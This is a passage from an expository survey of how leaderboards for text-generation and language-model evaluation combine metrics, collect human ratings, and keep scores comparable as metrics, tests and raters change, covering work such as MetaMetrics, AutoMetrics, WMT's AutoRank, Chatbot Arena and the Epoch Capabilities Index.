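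Maintaining GEM took a lot of practical work. Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *GEMv2*, report that managing the data centrally had made adding datasets too complicated. Computing every metric in one program caused conflicts between the required software packages and was hard for teams with little computing power. In the second version, each dataset has its own repository and a metric can run in an isolated software environment. Developers can submit outputs online, where GEM computes the scores and keeps the outputs for later research. This version had 40 datasets and 51 languages, though most of the languages appeared in only one dataset.

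Use of the shared scoring system seems to have declined anyway. In April 2024 the submission form on the GEM benchmark page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, showed an error, though the results page still worked. This was a single observation, and the fault may have been temporary. As of August 2026, no dataset on the GEM benchmark page had been updated since October 2024. Meanwhile, the associated research meeting has grown from 17 papers in 2021 to 77 in 2026, as listed on the ACL Anthology's page for the *Workshop on Natural Language Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics (GEM)*. According to the announcement of the latest meeting, ACL's *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop*, as language models improved, their errors became harder to spot and the systems harder to tell apart.

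### MetaMetrics

Later researchers took up the Billboard's ensemble more than its leaderboard. Winata and colleagues also combine existing metrics and fit the combination to human ratings, but with two other methods. The first, Bayesian optimization, tries different sets of weights and models how agreement with people depends on them to choose which weights to try next. It maximizes the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) directly, whereas the Billboard minimizes squared error. The second, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees. It can learn, for example, that one metric matters only when another is low, which a weighted sum can't express.

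Their translation experiment is a more realistic test than holding out one generator at a time. They fitted the combination to expert ratings from the 2020 to 2022 contests and tested it on the 2023 contest, which had new systems and texts. The figures are averages of several system-level and segment-level measures.

| 2023 contest | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of metrics | 0.827 |
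| MetaMetrics with XGBoost | 0.825 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble, the best existing metric | 0.825 |
| Unweighted average of metrics | 0.824 |
| MetaMetrics with Bayesian optimization | 0.819 |
| COMET | 0.779 |
| BLEU | 0.696 |

Winata and colleagues write that MetaMetrics outperforms all the baselines, including other ensembles, but in their table a simpler weighted average is slightly ahead. The differences among the top four are tiny. Combining metrics clearly beat BLEU and COMET, but MetaMetrics' elaborate fitting gave no measurable improvement over the simpler average, and neither was really better than the strongest single entry.

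The summarization results favor fitting more, though the test was easier. The combination was fitted to 30% of the SummEval ratings and tested on the remaining 70%. Using only conventional metrics, XGBoost reached an average τ of 0.210, compared with 0.151 for an unweighted average. But G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4, reached 0.422 on its own, and the best combination that included model judges reached 0.447. One strong new metric therefore correlated far better with the ratings than the best weighting of the old ones, which supports the Billboard's policy of admitting new metrics.

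### AutoMetrics

All these methods assume that suitable metrics already exist. A developer who has just built a travel planner may have a few dozen user ratings and no metric designed for the task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write new metrics for such cases. By default, it generates 17 judges, most of which score one criterion or follow a scoring rubric. It adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics, selects the 30 that seem most relevant and runs them on the rated outputs.

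A regression then keeps the best five. It uses partial least squares, which looks for the weights $w$, with a total length of 1, that maximize the covariance between the combined score and the human ratings $y$:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \text{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

Here $X$ holds the standardized metric scores. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its covariance with the ratings. If three metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are in the ratio 2:2:1, however similar the metrics are. An L1 penalty would often drop one of two similar metrics, and with few ratings the choice between them could be arbitrary. Partial least squares avoids that choice and can handle more metrics than rated texts.

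Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of output. The table gives Kendall's τ with human feedback, with the model Qwen3-32B as the judge. The MetaMetrics column comes from using XGBoost to refit its metrics to each task's training data.

| | Best existing metric | Plain model judge | MetaMetrics | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.127 | 0.316 |
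| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.204 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | –0.214 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | –0.119 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics has the highest figure in every row, but several leads are small. On travel plans, another judge-based method reached 0.353, with a margin of error of ±0.25. The result also depended on the judge. When GPT-4o mini replaced Qwen, AutoMetrics fell to –0.034 on travel plans, below a plain judge's 0.199. The paper reports a 33.4% gain over a plain judge on product descriptions, but the figures in its table give about 40%.

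The negative results for MetaMetrics point to a risk in any fitted combination of metrics. They occurred on the tasks with the fewest training examples, product descriptions (57) and travel plans (37), and no existing metric was designed for either. With so little data, a metric can match the ratings by chance and receive a large weight. AutoMetrics had the same problem in development tests on travel plans, where it did better with only its newly written judges (0.433) than with the bank of published metrics added (0.329).

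On the three datasets large enough for the comparison, agreement stopped improving at about 80 ratings. A Billboard uses far more than that, so refitting a metric whenever generators change may be practical. But the 80 ratings have to cover the new generators and the kinds of text that matter, and even then the correlations remain modest.

Ryan and colleagues also checked their metrics on outputs that a language model had deliberately made worse. The metrics scored the damaged version lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A Billboard could run the same check on every new generator without collecting ratings. The check would detect a metric that no longer penalized obvious damage, but not one that consistently scored a new style of good writing too low.

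Ryan and colleagues found that metrics written with one language model agreed less well with people when another model ran them. They recommend repeating the whole procedure when a better model comes out. An ensemble of model judges therefore needs refitting when its judges change, as well as when the generators do.

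## Leaderboards that keep collecting human judgments

The Billboard took its expert ratings from earlier studies, so it had no regular supply of ratings for new generators. Other leaderboards collect ratings as new generators arrive. They rank generators by human judgments and use metrics at most to select what people see or to reduce how many ratings people have to give.

### AutoRank as a filter

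In the 2025 WMT contest, AutoRank determined which systems people would rate. Kocmi and colleagues told participants in advance that the human ranking would supersede the automatic one.

AutoRank had to average metrics that use very different scales. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues took the average score $x_s$ of every system $s$ and rescaled it as

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}(x)}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

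where $Q_{100}$ is the best system's score and $Q_{25}$ is the score at the 25th percentile. They averaged the rescaled scores with equal weights, then mapped the results onto a line from 1 for the best system to $N$ for the worst of $N$ systems.

Suppose five systems score 90, 86, 84, 80 and 20 on one metric. The median is 84 and the 25th percentile is 80, so the rescaled scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0, –0.4 and –6.4. A simpler method that set the worst system to 0 and the best to 1 would squeeze the four good systems between 0.86 and 1, so the metric would have little influence on their order in the average. But the final mapping brings back some of this squeezing. If the averages over all metrics looked like these rescaled scores, the AutoRanks would be 1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 5, so the fourth-place system would have an AutoRank of only 1.6.

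For each language pair, the organisers first admitted the eight best systems in the "constrained" category, which is for small models with openly available weights. They then added the best remaining systems of any kind until they had about 18. Raters scored only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, because near-identical translations give little evidence of which system is better.

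Even after this filtering, the 14 language pairs with ESA ratings needed about 106,000 ratings, or roughly 2,100 hours of work at the average times Kocmi and colleagues report. The organisers left about as many entries in these pairs unrated as they rated, so rating everything the same way would have about doubled the work.

Admitting a weak system during screening wastes some rating time, but raters will still rank it correctly. They can't correct the exclusion of a good system, which keeps its AutoRank place as its official result.

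Egyptian Arabic shows how easily that could happen. Command A, which raters considered the second-best system, had an AutoRank of 8.6, worse than all but three of the 18 shortlisted systems. IRB-MT had the second-worst AutoRank on the shortlist, 11.1, yet raters placed it above 12 other entries, including Shy-hunyuan-MT, the AutoRank winner. IRB-MT may have reached the raters only because of the places reserved for constrained systems. Raters never saw the output of another 19 Arabic systems, so nobody knows how many of those wrote good Egyptian Arabic.

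The organisers could have estimated the damage by having people rate a small sample from a few randomly chosen excluded systems.

### Rating every system in 2026

Two changes made it more affordable for WMT to drop this screening in 2026. The first was dynamic sampling, in which raters see gradually fewer translations from the weaker systems. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 400 independent ratings has a standard error of 1 point, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 2 points. The smaller sample is enough to show that a system 15 points behind the leader will not win. Weak systems still get less attention, but this is now based on their human ratings instead of a metric's score.

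The second change was contrastive ESA, described earlier. In the Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the average time per segment fell by 31%, from 77.8 seconds with one translation on the screen to 53.7 seconds with three. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 points to 17.0. Adding a fourth translation did not further improve speed or agreement between raters.

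Showing a translation beside a stronger one can also lower its score. Zouhar and colleagues found this bias to be very small but consistent. Dynamic sampling could add to it slightly, since the leading systems will increasingly appear beside one another as weaker ones drop out. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the contest's findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

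### Crowd ratings on request

A team that misses WMT's deadline has to wait a year, but GENIE offered human ratings on request. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, including Kasai, introduced it in 2021. When a team uploaded its generator's outputs, GENIE automatically posted them to a crowdsourcing site, where paid workers judged qualities such as correctness, fluency and conciseness. GENIE covered translation, summarization, question answering and commonsense reasoning.

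Comparing these ratings with metric scores could reveal drift as it happened. The paper's 2022 version reports 50 submissions from 10 research groups. It also describes a statistical model that detects and excludes careless workers, which matters more when no organizer looks at each batch of ratings.

Each submission adds to the cost, though, so the leaderboard needs ongoing funding. A Billboard can score a hundred versions of a generator for almost nothing, while GENIE needs new human ratings for each one. GENIE is therefore better suited to testing a finished generator than to guiding its development.

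### Public arenas and the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 to collect judgments from visitors without paying them. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Chatbot Arena*, the site had collected about 240,000 votes.

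A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models may have faced only the strongest opponents. The arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a score $R$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A has 1,450 points and B has 1,400, the chance that A wins is $1/(1+10^{-0.125})$, or 57%, so voters still prefer B about 43% of the time. The 400 only sets the scale, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the win probabilities.

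A program fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose a new generator C has faced only a leader with 1,450 points and won 40% of the votes, while D has faced only a weak model with 1,200 points and won 70%. With the opponents' scores held fixed, C gets 1,380 points and D gets 1,347, so C ranks higher despite its lower win rate.

The correction depends on its main assumption, that one number can describe a generator. If C is better at programming and D at poetry, their order will depend on what visitors ask. Arena scores are also purely relative. Zouhar and colleagues prefer averages of direct ratings because these are easier to interpret and show how good a translation is, whereas a high Bradley–Terry score only shows that a model tends to beat the others. Voters may also become more demanding as models improve, and Bradley–Terry scores would not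 reflect that change.

Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In 2024 the arena's operators introduced "style control", which adds features such as answer length and formatting to the regression. If longer answers win more often, the regression attributes part of those wins to length rather than to the generator. This can remove the advantage of padding, but it may also penalize a generator whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

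### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the arena's reply

Teams can tune to a leaderboard even when its rankings come from human votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models on the arena and then choose which one to make public. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. Choosing a version this way is in effect re-ranking, with visitors' votes replacing a metric's scores.

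Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. Companies whose models appear more often see more of the visitors' requests, which they can use to train later models. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena.

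The arena's operators disputed much of the paper. They said that their policy on testing before release was public and open to all developers, and that the leaderboard showed scores only for models that developers had released, not the best score from private tests. They also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge, so a gain there need not produce the same gain among the arena's voters. They argued that any advantage from a lucky private test would fade as new votes came in.

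The last argument covers only one of the two ways private testing can help. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The version with the highest score will appear about 20 points too strong, and new votes will remove that advantage. But if voters really prefer one version, it will keep its lead. That is a problem if they prefer it for its style and the developer then releases a different version to the public.

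In a similar case in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had optimized for conversation, reached second place on the arena. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their policies. Requiring the tested and released models to be identical would prevent this mismatch, but it would not prevent developers from training on arena data.

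By January 2026 the arena had become a company, shortened its name from LMArena to Arena, and raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. It also sells evaluations to AI developers, so some companies on its leaderboard are potential customers.

### Correcting a metric with a rated sample

A metric can also reduce human work without excluding any system. Prediction-powered estimation, described earlier for comparing two systems, uses a small sample of human ratings to correct a metric's scores on a larger set. It also works for a single generator if people rate a random sample of its outputs.

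Suppose a metric gives a generator's outputs an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample that people have also rated, the human average is 0.70 and the metric's average is 0.78. The metric is 0.08 too generous on the sample, so the estimate becomes

$$0.80 + (0.70 - 0.78) = 0.72$$

The result differs from the plain human average of 0.70 because it also uses the metric's scores. The metric scored the sample slightly lower than the generator's other outputs, which suggests that the sampled outputs were slightly worse than usual.

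The correction removes the metric's average bias, but it is uncertain because the gap between human and metric scores varies between outputs. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, 100 ratings alone give a standard error of 0.020. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.18 and the number of unrated outputs is very large, the corrected estimate from the same 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.018. Without the metric, people would have to rate about 123 outputs to reach that precision.

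A poor metric could make the estimate worse, because its gaps might vary more than the human scores do. Gao and colleagues therefore use a version with a weight $\lambda$. With human scores $Y_j$ and metric scores $F_j$ for $L$ rated outputs, and metric scores alone for $U$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} F_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(Y_j - \lambda F_j\right)$$

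Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the calculation above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the metric. Two generators can be compared by replacing each score with the difference between their scores on the same input.

They tested the method on past WMT data where people had rated every output, so the true difference between two systems was known. In each trial they hid all but 20 to 200 of the human ratings and tried to estimate that difference. When they used GEMBA's scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

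With few ratings, the standard test can produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative. They also recommend rating both systems on the same inputs. On the three 2022 datasets, using different inputs at least doubled the variance of the corrected estimate. A leaderboard should therefore keep its source texts available for new generators, although reusing published texts brings its own problems.

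The sample must also come from the generator being scored. In the GenEval audit, applying the oldest generator's correction to Gemini would have lowered its GenEval score from 75.4 to 73.0, further from the human score of 93.1. The method can correct for metric drift only if people rate some outputs from each new generator.

The organizers also can't choose the sample for convenience. WMT showed its raters the texts on which systems differed most. This is an efficient way to find a winner, but the metric's average error on those texts may differ from its average error on the rest. Estimating the error for the whole test set would require a random sample or weights that account for how the texts were selected.

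### How much rating a metric can save

Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by the share of human ratings they save in this procedure. When there are many unrated outputs, that share is roughly the squared correlation between the metric's score differences and the raters' score differences. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is this share averaged over all pairs of systems.

| Contest data | Most useful metric | Ratings saved | Ratings saved with BLEU |
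|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |

These savings are modest, given that several of the metrics had system-level correlations above 0.9 on the same data. The saving depends on predicting on which sentences one system beats another, which is harder than ranking whole systems. The metric that ranks systems best may not save the most ratings. On the English–German data, an older version of COMET came first on soft pairwise accuracy but tenth on ratings saved, with 9.1%.

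A metric can save human raters a little work even if it disagrees with them. Squaring removes the sign of the correlation, and $\lambda$ can be negative, so a metric that reliably prefers worse translations would be as useful as one that reliably prefers better ones. The ratio is therefore a poor guide for anyone who plans to use the metric without human ratings. The ratio also comes from ratings of past systems, so a metric that saved 15% on those may save less on new ones. The corrected estimate would still be sound, but it would need more ratings.

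Better judges should save more human ratings, but the savings are limited when the generator is as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human ratings needed.

For example, suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also correct on 90. In the most favourable case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also marks ten correct answers as wrong, so half of its "wrong" verdicts are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge saves at most 44% of the human ratings. If both are 99% accurate, the maximum saving is 49.5%, and it approaches 50% as their accuracy approaches 100%. A judge with 95% accuracy could save up to 63% of the ratings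 for the generator with 90% accuracy.

The limit matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where a new generator may be better than every available judge. It doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the generator because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, real judges saved even less than the limit allows. The translation metrics that Gao and colleagues tested also saved far less than half of the human judgments, although translation ratings are graded rather than simply right or wrong.

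### Experts and crowdworkers

If metrics can replace only a small part of the human work, a leaderboard's choice of human judges matters a great deal. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in ten leading entries from the 2020 WMT contest, including human translations, for English–German and Chinese–English. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers' and clearly placed human translations above machine translations.

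Some metrics based on pre-trained language models agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did, so a leaderboard that used crowd ratings to correct such a metric could make the metric worse. Kasai and colleagues' smaller check of disputed ratings, described earlier, also mostly favoured the experts.

Collecting more crowd votes reduces random error but not the mistakes that voters share. Suppose 55% of voters prefer the more fluent of two translations because they don't notice that it reverses a dosage instruction. The result might look uncertain after 100 votes, but after 10,000 the wrong translation would lead by ten standard errors.

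Arena votes are harder to dismiss, because visitors judge answers to their own requests and usually know what they wanted. When Chiang and colleagues had experts review samples of arena conversations, the experts agreed with the visitors' votes in 72% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Visitors may be the best judges available on questions of taste, but someone who asks a legal or medical question may not know enough to judge the answer.

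Professional credentials don't guarantee reliable ratings either. After the 2025 contest, a translation researcher re-examined some of the English–Serbian ratings, which came from a paid "expert crowd" of bilingual native speakers. Kocmi and colleagues report that these raters had left invented words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. When a system wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic, raters sometimes marked every word as wrong, and their scores for such texts ranged from 10 to 90. At least two systems may have received lower scores than they deserved.

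WMT had dropped its usual quality checks that year because they were expensive and unreliable, and instead compared raters using the common set of translations mentioned earlier. Checking raters matters even more when a small sample corrects a metric, because a rater's mistake then affects the estimate for thousands of outputs that nobody has read. The method is unbiased only relative to the raters' judgments. If they consistently miss a kind of error, the method will adjust even an accurate metric's estimate to leave that error out.

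## Comparing scores after metrics, tests or raters change

If a leaderboard replaces its metric, readers may no longer be able to compare this year's scores with those from five years ago, which is the best feature of a fixed metric. If the test set, the references and the scoring program stay the same, scores can differ only because the outputs differ. A researcher can compare a new generator with one abandoned years ago without paying for ratings. Bias does no harm here as long as it affects both generators equally. A fixed metric also prevents anyone from moving a favourite up the table by switching metrics after seeing the results.

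The argument assumes that the metric measures old and new generators equally well, which often isn't true. BRIO and GPT-3 had ROUGE-L scores from the same program on the same articles, and people preferred the system with the lower score. Wanting a continuous record is still reasonable, and a leaderboard can keep that record even if it changes its metric.

### Re-scoring stored outputs

A Billboard stores generators' outputs and runs each new metric on them, so the same metric scores generators from 2022 and 2026 without anyone converting old BLEU scores. Kasai and colleagues present this as a way to preserve the long-term comparability that researchers value in BLEU. Developers can also download the outputs and compare them in any other way.

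The ensemble metric is harder to keep track of because the Billboard refits it whenever a new metric arrives. Each version gets a signature, a short label that identifies the test set, the references and the version number. For each signature, the Billboard stores the weights, the penalty λ and the list of metrics. If a team reports the signature with its score, others can use the same ensemble later.

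The weights alone may not be enough to reproduce a score, though, because the ensemble uses standardized scores. Suppose a translation scores 0.60 on a metric with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It is one standard deviation above average. If stronger generators raise the average to 0.55 and the board recalculates, the same translation is only half a standard deviation above average. Kasai and colleagues don't list the averages and standard deviations among the details they record.

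Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, also re-scores old results. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company found that a 60-second limit on a coding test was failing correct but slow programs, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test. In November 2026 it regraded every model on a physics test whose authors had improved the grading.

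Stored outputs are less useful if the metric disappears, which can happen to commercial model judges. In its January 2026 version, Artificial Analysis replaced two Gemini graders after Google deprecated them. In August it replaced three more graders with GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis reported that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same. A judge with downloadable weights avoids forced replacements but can still become outdated, as the older VQAScore judges did.

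A company can also change a model without changing its name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT's underlying model in March and June 2023 and found that its behaviour had changed on several tasks. A signature that recorded only the product's name would have been the same for both versions. A leaderboard can detect such a change in its judge by having the judge score the same stored outputs every month and checking whether the scores shift by more than their usual random variation.

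### New test items

Changing the test items causes a different problem from changing the metric, because the stored outputs cover only the old questions. If the organizers remove questions, they can recalculate every old score from the stored answers. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the organizers drop 40 that every model gets right, its score falls from 80% to 67%. If they add questions, they have to run every old model on the new questions, which is impossible for models whose owners have withdrawn them.

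Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, continually changes its test items. People write examples that they hope the current model will get wrong, and other people check that the examples are valid. The successful ones go into the next round, which usually has a stronger model to fool. This keeps the test from saturating, but it makes the scores depend on which model the writers were trying to fool. If a round keeps only examples that model A fails, A scores zero on them. Model B might score much higher because it makes different mistakes, even if it is no better overall.

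Kocmi and colleagues selected hard texts for the 2025 WMT contest without targeting a particular system. They used a program that predicts, from the source text alone, how well it will be translated. They averaged the predictions over each document's paragraphs, kept the hardest documents and removed badly formed texts by hand. For the speech texts, they collected about 2,700 videos per language, dropped 90% of the sampled clips when filtering for difficulty, and then kept about a third of the rest.

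Kocmi and colleagues applied this selection only to news, speech and social media, because they had too few texts of other kinds. Speech was the hardest category. They suggest that errors in the automatic transcripts made it difficult, but the selection may have contributed too.

WMT chooses new texts every year, partly so that they won't be in the systems' training data. An average score of 80 from human raters on the harder 2025 texts therefore doesn't mean the same as 80 in an earlier contest. To compare scores from the two years, WMT would need some systems that had translated both sets of texts. GenEval 2 changed the prompts and the metric but ran the same eight generators on the old and new versions, so their results could be used to relate scores on one version to scores on the other.

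### Linking tests through models that took both

Such overlap makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this for language models in general. It combines benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, not metrics of text quality, but older benchmarks also become too easy.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

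$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose an old and a new test both have a slope of 0.1, and three models have these scores:

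| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 82% | 18% |
| Newer model | not tested | 50% |

The middle model's score of 82% on the old test puts it about 15 points above that test's difficulty, because $\ln(0.82/0.18)/0.1 \approx 15$. Its score of 18% on the new test puts it about 15 points below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore about 30 points harder than the old one, and the newer model is about 30 points more capable than the older one.

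The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores close to zero or 100% give little information about a model's exact position.

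The link is only as accurate as the scores of the models that connect the tests. If the middle model's developers had tuned it to the old test and raised its score from 82% to 90%, the new test would appear 37 points harder instead of 30, and the newer model's score would be seven points too high. Ho and colleagues also think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet.

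The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues know isn't strictly true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that included images. The problem could be worse with text metrics. If BLEU and COMET rank two translation systems in opposite orders, no single scale can fit both results. A leaderboard doesn't need to link metrics if it has kept its systems' outputs, because it can run the new metric on all of them.

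### Whether a linked scale stays fixed

The units of the Epoch index are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. It refits the whole index as new results arrive. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI warns that it may revisit the two fixed points and that a model's score may shift slightly even if the model's own results haven't changed. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give its date.

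*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, limits this movement by fitting the scale to ten anchor benchmarks first, so recent benchmarks with few results can't distort the link between older and newer models. The scale then depends heavily on the anchors, so the paper tests them separately and refits the scale with another set to check for contamination.

Even a stable scale can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the Epoch index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity, such as task length, but that its numbers are less meaningful as a result. Epoch says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of those intervals comes from the statistical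 model's assumptions. The index is therefore better evidence that one AI model is ahead of another than that progress has doubled in speed.

### An index that starts again

Artificial Analysis, by contrast, doesn't adjust new scores to match old ones when it changes the tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. It replaces tests when they become too easy. The index had nine versions in 2026. In January, version 4.0 added three tests. By November the company had removed one of them and replaced the other two with newer versions of the same tests.

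Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 on 27 October 2026, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three others. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, whereas Claude Opus 5 had led version 4.1.1 in August with 63. A chart that joined the two versions would show the best score falling by five points, although the tests had changed. The lead over the best open-weight model, one whose weights developers can download, grew from three points to 12, which is just as hard to interpret because both the tests and the models had changed.

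*VentureBeat* reported a similar reset in January, when the top models scored 50 or below on the new version 4.0. The blogger datamager compared archived leaderboards and found that one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for one model. The blogger proposes an index in which published scores never change. That would make the record easier to cite, but any early mistake would be permanent.

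Scores within one version of the Intelligence Index are easy to understand because every model takes the same tests. But older models tend to drop out. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, keeps a gallery of 110 language models. On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 was released, he found total scores on it for only 15 of them. He stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately because a difference between them may come from the change in tests.

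Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index on the day it released version 5.0, evidently because it also saw the need for a longer record. The index puts models on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, the family of methods behind the Epoch index. The company now uses the Progress Index for charts over time and the Intelligence Index for listing the current leaders. A leaderboard for text could do the same, with one table for today's best metric and another for long-term comparisons.

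### Raters who become harder to please

People's standards can also change, although all these methods treat human judgment as fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The study included only frozen models, meaning dated versions that companies promise not to change and models with fixed downloadable weights.

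Even when the two models stayed the same, voters rejected both answers more often in 2024 than in 2023. Fourteen pairs of models had many votes in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The next table shows how fast this share rose in different groups of votes.

| Votes on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
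|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Easy one-question conversations in English | 1.30 |
| Pairs with votes over at least six months | 1.10 |
| The same voters over at least a month | 1.90 |
| New voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise also appeared on easy prompts and remained when the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, so harder questions alone don't explain it. A change in who voted could be only part of the cause, since the same voters became stricter. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

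The public data contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions and answers. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share. And the data can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting mistakes.

Rankings were more stable. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. The share fell in 2023, but that year had few votes, on a small set of models. This is reassuring for arenas that rank models by wins and losses, but not for leaderboards that average direct ratings. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes would not show that improvement. Across the whole site, it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

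### Using unchanged items to measure rater drift

A leaderboard can separate stricter raters from worse generators by including outputs that never change. Suppose raters give the best generator of 2025 an average of 84 points, and the best generator of 2026 gets only 82 from that year's raters. Both groups also rate the same old set of translations, which gets 80 in 2025 and 74 in 2026. The translations are identical, so the six-point fall must come from the raters or the rating procedure. The corrected difference between the generators is

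$$(82-84)-(74-80)=4$$

The new generator is four points better, not two points worse.

The same check can prevent a false alarm about metric drift. If a metric gives the new generator 88, six points above the raters' score, it seems to overrate the generator. But if it still gives the old translations 80, also six points above their new ratings, the raters have become stricter, since neither the translations nor the metric has changed. If the metric had matched the new ratings of the old translations but not those of the new generator, the generator's output would be the more likely cause of the gap. The GenEval audit avoided this problem by having the same people rate old and new generators together.

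Chen and colleagues tested the correction on 18 frozen models that had many votes. Without it, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. To correct each model's trend, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

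The correction assumes that raters become equally stricter about all outputs. This was roughly true for weak and strong models in the arena votes, where the monthly rise was 1.63 points for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest. It might not hold across different kinds of text. If readers tire of one writing style, a reference set without that style won't show the change. Frozen models also keep getting new questions, so Chen and colleagues recommend fixed questions with fixed answers as a stricter standard.

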